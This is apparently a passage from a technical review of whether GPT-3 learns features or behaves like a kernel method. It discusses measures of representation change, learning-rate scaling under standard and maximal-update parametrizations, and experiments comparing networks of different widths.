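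The NTK also takes a lot of computing power and memory to calculate. For GPT-3, the slopes of one output for one input are 175 billion numbers, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nam and colleagues left the NTK out of their comparison because they considered it infeasible to compute even for moderately sized image models.

Instead of asking how far the kernel drifts, Göring and colleagues also ask how much the network gains by not being a kernel method. Their feature-learning gap is

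Δ(m) = (test error of the NTK method) − (test error of the network),

with both trained on the same m examples. In the kernel regime, the gap approaches 0. One of their tests used a "staircase" function of 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. It is a sum of products such as z₇ + z₂z₇ + z₀z₂z₇, in which each product adds at least one new input. Once the training set reached about 1,000 examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude below the kernel's. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, the two methods performed about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples.

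A small gap may mean that the network didn't change, that it changed without improving, or that the initial kernel already suited the task. Nobody could calculate the gap for GPT-3 itself, because a standard kernel method compares every training example with every other.

### How far the weights move

A simpler measure is the relative change in a layer's weight matrix, ‖W_T − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖. It vanishes in the kernel regime, but for a wide layer it can also vanish when the network learns features.

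Under μP, each of the n² weights in a middle layer starts at a size of about 1/√n, so the layer's initial norm ‖W₀‖ is about √(n² × 1/n) = √n. One training step changes each weight by about 1/n, so the norm of the change is about √(n² × 1/n²) = 1. The ratio of the change to the initial norm is therefore about 1/√n, or 0.009 at GPT-3's width of 12,288. But the units in this layer still change by order 1, because each unit adds up n small effects with matching signs. Under SP, with a learning rate proportional to 1/n, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1/n, or 0.00008. These figures leave out constant factors and cover only one step, so they are not estimates for GPT-3, but they show that a small relative change in the weights isn't evidence of lazy training.

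Large changes in the weights can be just as misleading. In the weight-decay experiment, the sum of the squared weights fell from 3,100 to about 0.00002 while the network learned nothing.

### Alignment with the task

None of the measures of movement so far takes account of whether a change suits the task. A researcher can do this by replacing the initial kernel with one built from the correct answers. If y is the list of labels, written as +1 or −1, the entry of the label kernel yyᵀ for two inputs is the product of their labels. The measure is

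representation–label alignment = CKA(F, yyᵀ).

In the four-sentence example, with topic as the label, tripling the topic unit raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.99. In the kernel regime, the alignment stays at its initial value, which need not be low. The alignment can also be computed with the NTK instead of the feature kernel.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, found a case in which representation–label alignment gives the wrong result. They had two-layer networks classify random clouds of points, and varied the number of dimensions each cloud spanned. More dimensions make the classes harder to separate, so the untrained network starts with a less useful representation. The alignment measure ranked these starting representations in the wrong order. Using the measure on a language model also requires choosing the labels. The next word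 fragment is the obvious choice, but it has tens of thousands of possible values, and labels based on grammar or topic would give different kernels.

The neural feature ansatz avoids labels by comparing the network's weights with its own output. (An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer.) Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that in trained networks, approximately,

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over inputs x of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

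Here W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, and ∇f(x) lists how steeply the output changes with each number in the input. The left side describes how strongly the first layer responds to each direction in the input, and the right side describes how strongly the output responds. For example, if the correct answer depends on only one of 30 input numbers, a network that has learned this should have its largest first-layer weights on that number. Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", but say that it often predicts the main directions of W₁ᵀW₁ very accurately and that similar rules hold in deeper layers. Theorists have only partly explained why the rule works.

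In the kernel regime, the left side keeps its random initial value, which is nearly the same in every direction if the first layer is wide. The right side changes as the network learns, so the two sides usually won't match. But if the correct answer depends only on the length of the input vector, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a network in this regime that has fitted the data also has a right side that is the same in every direction. It then satisfies the ansatz even though its first layer hasn't changed.

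### Strong features and useful features

Göring and colleagues tested whether measures of feature-learning strength also reflect the quality of the features, meaning how much the features reduce errors on new data. They trained the same networks on correct labels and on shuffled ones. A network can memorize shuffled labels, but nothing it learns from them helps with new examples, so a measure of strength that also tracked quality should clearly separate the two cases.

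In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, NTK drift did not distinguish training with correct labels from training with shuffled ones. In a multilayer perceptron trained on the staircase function, it did at first, rising at around 3,000 examples only when the labels were correct. When the researchers multiplied the perceptron's output by 100, the difference in drift disappeared, but they report that the errors on new data stayed largely the same.

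They also tested a measure based on the feature kernel, which can be broken down into independent components. They counted how many components they needed to reproduce 95% of the function the network had learned. A small number indicates strong feature learning. The results were again much the same for correct and shuffled labels, on both photographs and staircase functions.

A third measure, from interpretability research, estimates how much of a layer represents each input feature alone. With correct labels, it showed a distinctive pattern in the first layer, where a few features took up most of the space, but the pattern faded in deeper layers. Researchers can also check that the features with the most space are the right ones only if they already know which inputs matter.

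Nam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own measure, which does not require the initial weights. In strongly feature-learning networks with C classes, the last hidden layer often varies along only about C directions, the minimum that the output needs. Their low-rank measure is 1 minus the CKA between the last hidden layer's kernel and a kernel that contains only those directions, so 0 indicates the richest training. An image network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.031 with correct labels and 0.034 with fully shuffled labels, although its accuracy on new images was 95.0% with correct labels and 9.5% with shuffled ones.

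They also built a task in which feature learning hurts performance. The first ten pixels of each handwritten digit image encoded the correct label in the training set but a random label in the test set. A fully trained network relied on those pixels and did badly on the test, while a network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better.

These experiments show convincingly that a representation can change a great deal without becoming useful for new data. The measures may still correctly capture how much it changes, because memorizing random labels may well require a network to reorganize its representations. Strength and quality are also sometimes related. In an appendix, Göring and colleagues report that their component measure tracks errors on new data if they apply it to the correct function instead of the learned one. But a researcher who knows the correct function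 could measure those errors directly.

The evidence comes mostly from small image networks and artificial functions. One exception is a two-layer transformer that Nam and colleagues trained on arithmetic modulo 97. After 200 steps, it had memorized the training examples but got only 5.2% of new ones right, and its low-rank score was 0.51. By step 3,000, it got 99.8% right, and the score had fallen to 0.11. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking. In this case, richer training and better performance went together. The low-rank measure would be hard to apply to GPT-3 because it assumes fewer outputs than units and roughly balanced classes. GPT-3 has about 50,000 possible outputs, which are word fragments, and a width of only 12,288 units. Some of those fragments are also far more common than others.

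### Different ways of learning features

Chou and colleagues object that the division into lazy and rich training puts very different kinds of learning into one category. They look at the cloud of points that a layer produces for each class of inputs, such as all pictures of cats. Suppose someone splits the classes into two groups at random and projects the clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions. If the clouds are compact and well arranged, a flat boundary can still separate the groups when few dimensions remain. The researchers measure this with

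manifold capacity = (number of classes) / (fewest dimensions in which the groups can still usually be separated).

If ten classes need 50 dimensions, the capacity is 0.2, and if they need only 20, it is 0.5. In the kernel regime, training does not change the capacity.

Chou and colleagues varied the richness of training by changing the scale of the network's output, as Chizat and colleagues had done. In the two-layer networks, the increase in capacity reflected this scale better than accuracy, weight change or label alignment did. They also proved that for a two-layer network with fixed output weights, capacity after one gradient step rises with the learning rate, and accuracy rises with capacity. The proof covers only that step and assumes that the width, input size and number of training examples all grow in proportion.

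Capacity also depends on the shape of the clouds. The researchers give the approximation

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R is the radius of a typical cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is roughly the number of dimensions in which it spreads. A network with R = 1 and D = 10 has a capacity of 0.2. It can double this by halving D to 5, or by shrinking R to 0.58. When Chou and colleagues moved their two-layer networks from lazy to richer training, both R and D fell. With richer training still, D continued to fall but R grew again. A single score for richness would not reveal this change of strategy.

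Chou and colleagues' experiment with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, shows why the starting point matters too. They trained networks with 300 hidden units on standard neuroscience tasks, such as perceptual decisions, and varied the rank of the initial weights, meaning the number of independent patterns in them. Earlier work had called the training of low-rank networks richer because their weights changed more. In this experiment, all the networks ended with about the same capacity, and the low-rank ones changed more because they started with less capacity. The low-rank networks' final clouds also had a larger radius and fewer dimensions.

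More feature learning isn't always better. In another experiment, the researchers trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained a new output layer to recognize the 100 classes of a related dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes improved as training became richer, then dropped sharply at the richest settings. Accuracy on the original ten classes showed no such drop. Pretraining is valuable because it helps with other tasks, so a measure based only on the original task could overrate a pretrained model's features.

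Chou and colleagues argue convincingly that "rich" covers several kinds of change, but they mainly studied the last layers of fairly small networks and left transformers to future work. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) builds on their geometric measures to study grokking. Measuring capacity also requires a researcher to decide what the classes are. When the network is a language model, this is as difficult as choosing labels.

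### An unsettled definition

Researchers disagree about what a feature is, as well as about how to measure feature learning. According to Göring and colleagues, NTK-based work treats the gradients of the output with respect to the weights as the features. Work on the last hidden layer uses the independent components of its kernel, and some interpretability research uses directions in a hidden layer. Simon and colleagues list as open problems how to define a feature formally and how the features that interpretability researchers describe relate to the lazy–rich distinction. They also note that there is no single way to compare two sets of representations, because the available measures capture different aspects of their geometry.

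The only agreed requirement for feature learning is that hidden activations change during training. This is so easy to meet that the rotated vectors do, as does the network that weight decay shrank to almost nothing. A claim that GPT-3 learns features is informative only if it means more than this, such as that its representations changed far more than they would have in lazy training, or that the changes help it predict text.

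Developers often release only a model's final weights, which limits the choice of measure. Measures based on individual activations or weights need the exact initial values, but a change in the feature kernel can be estimated without them. Each entry of the initial kernel is an average over n units, so the kernels from two random initializations of the same wide network differ only by order 1/√n. A researcher can therefore replace the missing initial network with a new random one that has the same architecture and initialization rule. This substitution can reveal a large change in the kernel, but it can't confirm that a network is lazy, because the error it introduces is about as large as the change expected in the kernel regime.

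| Measure | What it detects | Does it need the initial weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative activation change | Any movement of the representations, including rotation | Yes |
| Relative change of the feature kernel | Changes in lengths and angles, including uniform rescaling | A new random network is a good substitute if the model is wide |
| CKA of feature kernels | Changes in the pattern of similarities, mainly in directions with large variation | As above |
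| NTK drift | Changes in how the output depends on the weights of any layer | As above |
| Error of the linearized network | Departure of the output from a straight-line approximation | Yes |
| Feature-learning gap | Lower test error than a kernel method with the network's NTK | A new random network is a good substitute if the model is wide |
| Relative weight change | Movement of the weights, whether or not it affects the representations | Yes |
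| Representation–label alignment | Match between similarities and chosen labels | Only to measure the change, and a new random network is a good substitute if the model is wide |
| Neural feature ansatz | Match between first-layer weights and the output's sensitivity to the input | No |
| Low-rank measure | Whether the last hidden layer keeps only the directions the output needs | No |
| Manifold capacity | How easily chosen classes can be separated | Only to measure the change, and a new random network is a good substitute if the model is wide |

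## Does the way GPT-3 was trained allow feature learning?

The way GPT-3 was trained probably allows feature learning, at least in the hidden layers. In theory, a network with the standard parametrization (SP) must either stop learning features or become unstable as it gets wider. Yet engineers train large language models in roughly this way, and the models work. The most convincing explanation is that engineers use higher learning rates than the theory allows, and that language models can tolerate the consequences. OpenAI's published learning rates for GPT-3 are high enough for this explanation to apply.

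### Learning rates that should be too high

For SP networks trained with SGD, the theory requires a learning rate that falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the width. If a network is made 16 times wider, its learning rate should therefore be divided by at least 16. In practice, engineers usually find the best rate by trial and error at each size. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best rate often falls only like 1/√n, which means dividing it by just four for a network 16 times wider. In theory, the output at such rates should grow without bound as width increases, but the networks train well.

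Early recovery doesn't explain the higher learning rates, even though the theory describes infinite width and finite networks might recover from an early blow-up. Lewkowycz and colleagues had found such recovery in a simplified network with two layers, no activation function and a squared-error loss. When Haas and colleagues analysed the same network under SP, the highest stable learning rate still fell like 1/n.

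### Effective and propagating updates

Another possibility is that the theory overestimates how strongly a change in the weights affects the units. To test this, Haas and colleagues separate two sources of change in a layer. Let x be the list of values that a layer receives from the layer below, W its matrix of weights, and h = Wx the sums that enter its units. Training changes these sums by

Δh = (ΔW)x + W₀(Δx),

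where W₀ is the initial matrix, ΔW and Δx are the changes since initialization, and x is the current list of values. The term (ΔW)x is the effective update, which comes from the layer's own weights. The term W₀(Δx) is the propagating update, which comes from changes in earlier layers.

A layer's representation can change solely because updates to earlier layers change its input. In one experiment with a GPT-style model, the activations of the last normalization layer changed by about the same amount at every width, but the contribution of the layer's own weights shrank as the model got wider. A researcher who measured only the activations would have concluded that this layer was still learning.

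The size of each update depends on alignment, the extent to which the n products in each sum have the same sign. As before, the sum is of order n if all the products have the same sign and of order √n if their signs are random. Infinite-width theory predicts that ΔW is aligned with x in every layer, because gradient descent uses x to compute ΔW. It also predicts that the initial output weights are aligned with the changes in the last hidden layer, because the gradient that caused those changes passed through the output weights.

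### The rival explanation

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) questioned in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* whether this alignment lasts through training. If it faded, more of the products would cancel, and a learning rate up to √n times higher would be safe. They also showed that an SP network can learn features and keep a stable output if the initial output weights stay unaligned with the changes below them and each type of layer has a suitable learning rate. Under those conditions, theory and practice would no longer conflict.

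One study measured alignment in transformers as an exponent of n, which is 0.5 when the signs are random and 1 when alignment is complete. With Adam, the exponent in the feedforward layers started at 0.5 and never exceeded 0.8. In the output layer of models using standard parameterization (SP), it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers concluded that the earlier theory might be too cautious about learning rates.

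Haas and colleagues object that this measurement combines the initial weights with the changes in them. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs of size 1, initial weights of size 0.01, and changes of size 0.0001 that are perfectly aligned with the inputs. The initial weights contribute about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 to each sum, and the changes also contribute 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1. But the combined alignment exponent is only 0.54, because the initial weights account for nearly all of the matrix's size. A moderate exponent can therefore occur even when the changes are perfectly aligned.

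They instead measured the alignment of ΔW with x, and of W₀ with Δx, separately in GPT-style models of different widths. Alignment tended to weaken during training, but by about the same proportion at every width. After about 2,000 batches of text, the exponent relating alignment to width was much closer to 0 than to the −0.5 that the rival explanation requires. This is good evidence against that explanation early in training, but 2,000 batches are only about 2% as many as GPT-3 was trained on, so alignment might still become more dependent on width later.

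Everett and colleagues' own search for the best learning rates, which covered much longer training, also supports alignment. They trained transformers of 14 widths, from 128 to 16,384, for 50,000 steps each. For Adam under SP, the learning rate of the hidden and output layers should fall as 1/n with width n if alignment is complete, and as 1/√n if there is none. The researchers applied each rule and checked whether the best setting still changed with width. Under the complete-alignment rule, the remaining exponent for SP was −0.05, so the rule accounted for almost all of the dependence on width. Under the no-alignment rule, the remaining exponents for SP, NTK and μP ranged from −0.58 to −0.69, so the best rates still fell much faster than the rule prescribed.

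The test errors were less decisive. In the largest SP model, the complete-alignment rule gave a cross-entropy loss of 2.572 and the no-alignment rule 2.575 (lower is better). For NTK and μP, the no-alignment rule did slightly better. Neither rule describes every setting, but a loss of alignment is unlikely to be the main reason SP tolerates high learning rates.

### How the loss function makes a difference

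Haas and colleagues attribute the tolerance mainly to the loss function, the formula that measures a model's error. A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for each word fragment in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next fragment.

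What matters for training is the slope of the loss with respect to each output:

- With squared error, the slope is f − y (up to a constant factor), where f is the output and y is the target.
- With cross-entropy, the slope is p − y, where p is the probability and y is 1 for the correct fragment and 0 for the others.

Suppose a high learning rate pushes an output to 111 when its target is 1. Under squared error, the slope of the loss is 110, so the next step is 110 times larger than it would be for an error of 1. The output lands even further from the target, and the steps keep growing. Under cross-entropy, the slope stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits become, so this feedback loop never starts.

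In the earlier example of an SP network with two hidden layers, a learning rate proportional to 1/√n kept the hidden units learning at any width, but the output grew like √n. Yang and Hu's classification therefore excludes this case as unstable. Still, an engineer who only needs the softmax probabilities can accept the growing output to get feature learning.

Haas and colleagues made this argument precise for multilayer perceptrons with at least two hidden layers, trained by SGD under SP with a learning rate of η/nᶜ.

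| Learning rate | Logits | Change in hidden layers after the first | Training with cross-entropy | Training with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c ≥ 1 | Stay bounded | Shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n | Stable | Stable |
| ½ < c < 1 | Grow like n/nᶜ | Shrinks like √n/nᶜ | Controlled divergence | Blows up |
| c = ½ | Grow like √n | Does not depend on width | Controlled divergence | Blows up |
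| c < ½ | Grow without bound | Grows without bound | Blows up | Blows up |

In controlled divergence, the logits grow without bound as width increases, but the gradients and hidden activations stay stable. The researchers also list the loss as stable, which seems too strong for new examples, since the loss on a confident mistake grows with the gap between the logits. Training can still continue because it depends on the loss's slope, which stays bounded.

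Controlled divergence doesn't guarantee feature learning. With c = 0.75, the changes in the hidden layers still vanish as width grows, though more slowly than in the kernel regime. These layers learn equally at every width only when c = ½, which gives the highest stable learning rate. Even then, the first layer's changes shrink like 1/n. The proof also assumes a fixed number of training steps, as Yang and Hu's does.

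Experiments with perceptrons support the explanation. In a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, the hidden layer's effective updates stayed the same size as the width n grew, and this was already clear at widths up to 512. In eight-layer networks, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n with cross-entropy and as 1/n with squared error. With SGD, cross-entropy also gave much higher accuracy than squared error under SP, but the gap was much smaller under μP. This fits the idea that cross-entropy helps SP networks by letting them learn features, since μP networks learn features with either loss.

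### Tests on GPT-style models

Haas and colleagues also trained six-block transformers with widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 on web text for 10,681 steps. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters. With SGD, both the best learning rate and the highest stable rate fell approximately like 1/√n as the width n increased, as the theory for cross-entropy predicts.

Language models are usually trained with Adam, which has different thresholds. In an SP network, the hidden layers learn equally at every width when the learning rate falls like 1/n. The logits, however, stay bounded in the infinite-width limit only if the rate falls like 1/(n√n), as in the kernel regime. Between these two rates, training is in controlled divergence. Haas and colleagues only sketch the proof of this result for Adam.

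In their transformers, the best rate for Adam fell even more slowly, roughly as 1/√n. They attribute this to layer normalization, which rescales each representation to a standard size and then multiplies every entry by a trainable weight. Each of these weights acts on a single number, so no sum over n terms amplifies its updates. It therefore learns very slowly if the rate falls with width. A higher overall rate helps these weights keep learning, while the rescaling keeps the rest of the network stable. When the researchers froze the trainable weights, the exponent moved from about −½ towards −1.

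These exponents are approximate because they come from only three widths and, for Adam, a single run at each setting. Trends at practical widths can also differ from those in the infinite-width limit. In one experiment with three-layer perceptrons trained by SGD, Haas and colleagues estimated that the predicted exponents would start to hold only at a width of about 40 million.

The transformer experiments revealed another reason SP may work for language models. With Adam and a rate proportional to 1/n, the hidden layers learned at every width, but the logits did not grow as the theory predicts. The updates were still aligned with the initial output weights. The prediction failed because the theory assumes a network much wider than its number of outputs, whereas these models had far more outputs than units.

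GPT-3 also has more outputs than units, because its vocabulary contains about 50,000 fragments. By a standard estimate for random matrices, the initial output weights can amplify the typical size of a change by at most about 1 + √(width/vocabulary), which is 1.12 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 1.50 for the largest. This maximum grows by a third over a 16-fold increase in width, while the limit theory predicts fourfold growth. GPT-3's hidden layers could therefore have learned features without its logits diverging much.

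### GPT-3's learning rates

Brown and colleagues published the width, depth, batch size and learning rate of all eight GPT-3 models. The last two columns of the table below show how the effective update in a hidden layer should scale when the weight changes are aligned with the incoming values (width × rate) and when they are not (√width × rate).

| Width | Layers | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate | Width × rate | √width × rate |
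|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 12 | 0.5 million | 0.00060 | 0.46 | 0.017 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 0.5 million | 0.00030 | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| 1,536 | 24 | 0.5 million | 0.00025 | 0.38 | 0.010 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 1 million | 0.00020 | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| 2,560 | 32 | 1 million | 0.00016 | 0.41 | 0.008 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 2 million | 0.00012 | 0.49 | 0.008 |
| 5,140 | 40 | 2 million | 0.00010 | 0.51 | 0.007 |
| 12,288 | 96 | 3.2 million | 0.00006 | 0.74 | 0.007 |

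From the smallest model to the largest, the width n rises by a factor of 16 and the learning rate falls by a factor of 10, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.83. Haas and colleagues plot the same data in an appendix and give an exponent of −0.648. That figure matches a line from the second-smallest model to the largest, which leaves out the smallest model, whose learning rate is twice that of the next. A fit to all eight models gives about −0.77. By all three estimates, the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n.

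OpenAI trained the models with Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate λ at each step. As in the earlier example, if a unit's n incoming values are of order 1, the effects of these changes on the unit add up to about nλ. They add up because each weight's gradient is its incoming value multiplied by a number shared by the whole unit. When a similar input passes through the layer again, all the changes therefore push the unit in the same direction.

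The product of width and learning rate is 0.46 for the smallest model and 0.74 for the largest, so the hidden-layer update in a single step should not shrink as the models get wider. In the kernel regime, the learning rate would have fallen by a factor of 64 instead of 10, and the product would have dropped from 0.46 to 0.12. These products don't estimate how far the units moved, because the calculation leaves out constant factors and assumes perfect alignment.

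The conclusion depends on the updates being aligned with the incoming values. If they were not, their size would follow the last column, which falls by a factor of 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest. The separate measurements by Haas and colleagues make this less likely, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat them on GPT-3 without its weights.

The embedding layer selects a first vector for each word fragment instead of adding up n inputs, so each entry of that vector moves by about λ per step whatever the width. λ was ten times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. GPT-3's first vectors may therefore have stayed closer to their random starting values than those of the smaller models. Later layers could still build useful representations from them, and Yang and Hu's definition only requires the last hidden layer to change.

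The exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width, because batch size and depth changed too. Larger batches often permit higher learning rates, so the rate might have fallen faster if batch size had stayed fixed. Brown and colleagues also don't show that their rates were the best ones, though the products in the table depend only on the rates they used.

A more serious problem is that the table compares single steps. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens (word fragments), but the smallest took about 600,000 steps and the largest about 94,000. The largest model's hidden layers had fewer steps to change, although its larger batches probably made each step more reliable.

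The initialization is uncertain too, because Brown and colleagues write that they used GPT-2's "modified initialization" but don't give the values. If the initial weights did not shrink like 1/√n, the models did not strictly follow SP. The estimate of nλ doesn't depend directly on the initial weights, because GPT-3 normalizes the values that enter each block. But the initial weights determine the size of the original sums, and therefore how large a change of nλ is relative to them.

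### Depth and training time

There are two other arguments that GPT-3 escapes the kernel limit whatever its learning rate. One is the reply on LessWrong that engineers add depth as well as width. But the ratio of depth to width peaks at 1/43 in the second-smallest GPT-3 model and is about 1/128 in the three largest, so by this argument the largest models would be the closest to the kernel limit.

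The ratio of depth to width may also be the wrong quantity for transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. Work reviewed by Haas and colleagues found that if each layer's contribution to such a network shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the depth, taking the width to infinity and then the depth gives the same result as doing so in the reverse order. Engineers can then increase depth and width independently. In Haas and colleagues' own perceptron experiments, deeper networks followed the infinite-width predictions for stable learning rates more closely than shallow ones.

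The argument from training time is stronger. In Yang and Hu's theorem, the number of training steps stays fixed while width grows without bound, but GPT-3 trained for many more steps than it has units in a layer. Dividing 300 billion tokens by the full batch size of 3.2 million gives 93,750 steps, nearly eight times the width. The actual number was higher because the batches started small. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reports that the batch size grew linearly from 32,000 tokens to full size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens, which would bring the total to between 95,000 and 107,000 steps.

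The theorem therefore can't show that GPT-3 is a kernel method. But some infinite-width predictions can still hold after a long training run. Everett and colleagues trained every model for more steps than its width, and a rule that assumes a fixed training time still predicted how the best learning rates would scale. By the ratio of training steps to width, too, the largest GPT-3 model is closer to the theory's conditions than the smallest, whose ratio is about 780.

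Even if each step were random, the extra steps could move a weight in GPT-3 by more than its initial size. Suppose each step moved the weight by 0.00006 in a random direction. After 93,750 steps, it would have drifted by about √93,750 × 0.00006 = 0.018. Under SP, a typical hidden weight at this width starts at about 1/√12,288 = 0.009, so the drift would be about twice the initial size. The true drift from random steps was probably smaller, because engineers usually lower the learning rate during training. Still, a drift of this size is far from the kernel regime, in which weights barely move. It would also change the representations, but random changes would satisfy only the weakest definition of feature learning.

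## Do language models approach the infinite-width limit that learns features?

Early in training, language models trained under μP behave much like wider versions of themselves, which suggests that they are close to the infinite-width limit that learns features. The agreement fades as training continues, sooner in narrower models. GPT-3 predates μP, so these results are only indirect evidence about it.

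As networks get wider under μP, they approach a limit in which representations change during training. If a network of width 4,000 is already close to that limit, doubling its width should make little difference to its best learning rate, its loss curve (its error over the course of training), its predictions or its internal statistics. Nobody can train an infinitely wide transformer, so researchers compare finite ones and check whether the differences shrink as width grows.

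### Why the best settings might not depend on width

Before training, engineers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue that the best values should carry over from narrow to wide networks if the hyperparameters are defined with the right scaling for width. They illustrate this with a sum of random numbers. Suppose a program adds n numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, and multiplies the sum by a constant c, and the ideal result has a typical size of 2. The sum has a typical size of √n, so the best c is 0.2 for 100 numbers and 0.02 for 10,000. If the program multiplies by α/√n instead, the best α is 2 in both cases, so a test on 100 numbers is enough to find it. Hyperparameters resemble α under μP and c under SP.

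For transformers, μP also changes attention. An attention head compares two vectors with d entries each by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Standard transformers divide this sum by √d, which suits random vectors. Training correlates the two vectors, so the products tend to share a sign and their sum grows roughly in proportion to d. μP therefore divides by d instead.

In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the best learning rate for a multilayer perceptron under the standard parametrization (SP) shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under the maximal update parametrization (μP), the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text showed the same contrast.

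SP models also did worse than μP models of the same width when each used its best learning rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to layers that learn at different speeds. The logits change faster in wider SP transformers, so engineers have to lower the learning rate to control them, and the word vectors then barely train. This may have happened in the largest GPT-3 model.

### Tuning GPT-3 on a small model

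The researchers then tested the method on the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, which has 32 layers of width 4,096. They made a small copy by reducing the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and trained it 467 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion. The cost of training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the whole search cost

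40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion),

or about 7% of the cost of training the large model once. They copied the best settings to the large model without tuning it any further.

The table compares the result with the published GPT-3 models and with a second run of the 6.7-billion-parameter model that used the original settings. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation. In the few-shot versions, the prompt begins with some worked examples.

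| Test | 6.7B, μP | 6.7B, second run | 6.7B, original | 13B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.98 | 2.03 | not given | not given |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 72.4% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 71.3% |

The μP model did better than the original on most tests and about as well as the model with twice as many parameters. But the improvement can't all be credited to μP, because the runs also differed in other ways. The μP model used a newer form of attention that encodes the relative positions of words, which the second run lacked by mistake. The μP model also used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because its training had kept failing, and its learning rate fell to zero in a straight line instead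 of following OpenAI's original curve. Its settings came from a search over 467 runs, while the second run reused the old settings.

The search probably made the hidden layers learn faster too. It selected a learning rate of 0.006 for the small model. If that rate applied to all the weights, the corresponding rate under μP for the large model's hidden layers was 0.006 × 256/4,096 = 0.000375, about three times OpenAI's original 0.00012. Yang, Hu and colleagues suspect that such higher rates caused the failures with 16-bit numbers.

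This experiment shows that a recipe designed to preserve feature learning works at the scale of a GPT-3 model and can at least match the original recipe. It doesn't show that the original model learned features. The improvement doesn't imply that the original was lazy either, since better settings could also have improved a model that was already learning features.

Successful transfer is also only weak evidence that a model is close to the infinite-width limit. If the copy of width 256 had already computed nearly the same function as the large model, the large model would have been unnecessary. The best hyperparameters must therefore converge at a much smaller width than the function does, and *Tensor Programs V* leaves the reason as an open question. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that, under μP, a few summary statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and roughly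 determine the best hyperparameters.

### Comparing whole networks

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained μP networks of many widths and compared their losses, their answers to individual test questions and their representations. The main experiments used each training example only once, or used heavily altered copies of it.

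The width at which networks began to agree depended on the task:

- On CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, image networks of width 128 already matched wider ones for a full pass through the data.
- On ImageNet, a more varied collection of photographs, a width of about 512 was nearly enough for four passes.
- On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, four-layer transformers that filled in missing words needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass.

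GPT-3's width of 12,288 is well above all of these widths. As the networks grew wider, their scores for the correct answer on individual test items converged, and so did their feature kernels and the transformers' attention patterns.

Training also changed the representations. In the image networks, the sums entering the units followed a bell-shaped distribution before training and a clearly different one afterwards, which was almost the same at every large width. In the transformers, the distribution stayed roughly bell-shaped but differed from the one at initialization. The experiment is better evidence for the feature-learning limit than hyperparameter transfer is, because it shows that networks of different widths changed their representations in the same way.

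The agreement depended on μP. Vyas and colleagues set up two series of image networks that were identical at width 128, then widened one under μP and the other under the NTK parametrization. In the NTK series, wider networks trained more slowly and their tangent kernels aligned less with the task. In another comparison, transformers under the standard parametrization with a fixed learning rate failed to learn once they were wide enough.

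Language models moved away from the limit during training. At first, models of different widths had the same loss, but then the narrowest fell behind, followed by the next narrowest. The same happened in a larger test with GPT-2-style models trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. GPT-3 was trained on 120 times as many tokens, so it may not have stayed close to the limit despite its greater width.

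Part of the gap between narrow and wide networks is noise. Each network's output depends on its random initial weights, and the resulting variance shrinks in inverse proportion to width. Averaging the outputs of many networks trained from different initial weights removes this noise. But when Vyas and colleagues did this, the average of several narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. They call the remaining gap the "bias of narrower width", and in their narrower networks it was much larger than the effect of noise.

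They traced this bias in a small lazy network, where a fixed kernel divides the task into components that the network learns at different speeds. Narrowing the network hardly changed the speeds, but it shifted more of the task into the slow components. The final tangent kernels of the CIFAR-5m networks showed a similar pattern.

Late in training, the loss at width n closely followed

loss = C/n^β + D,

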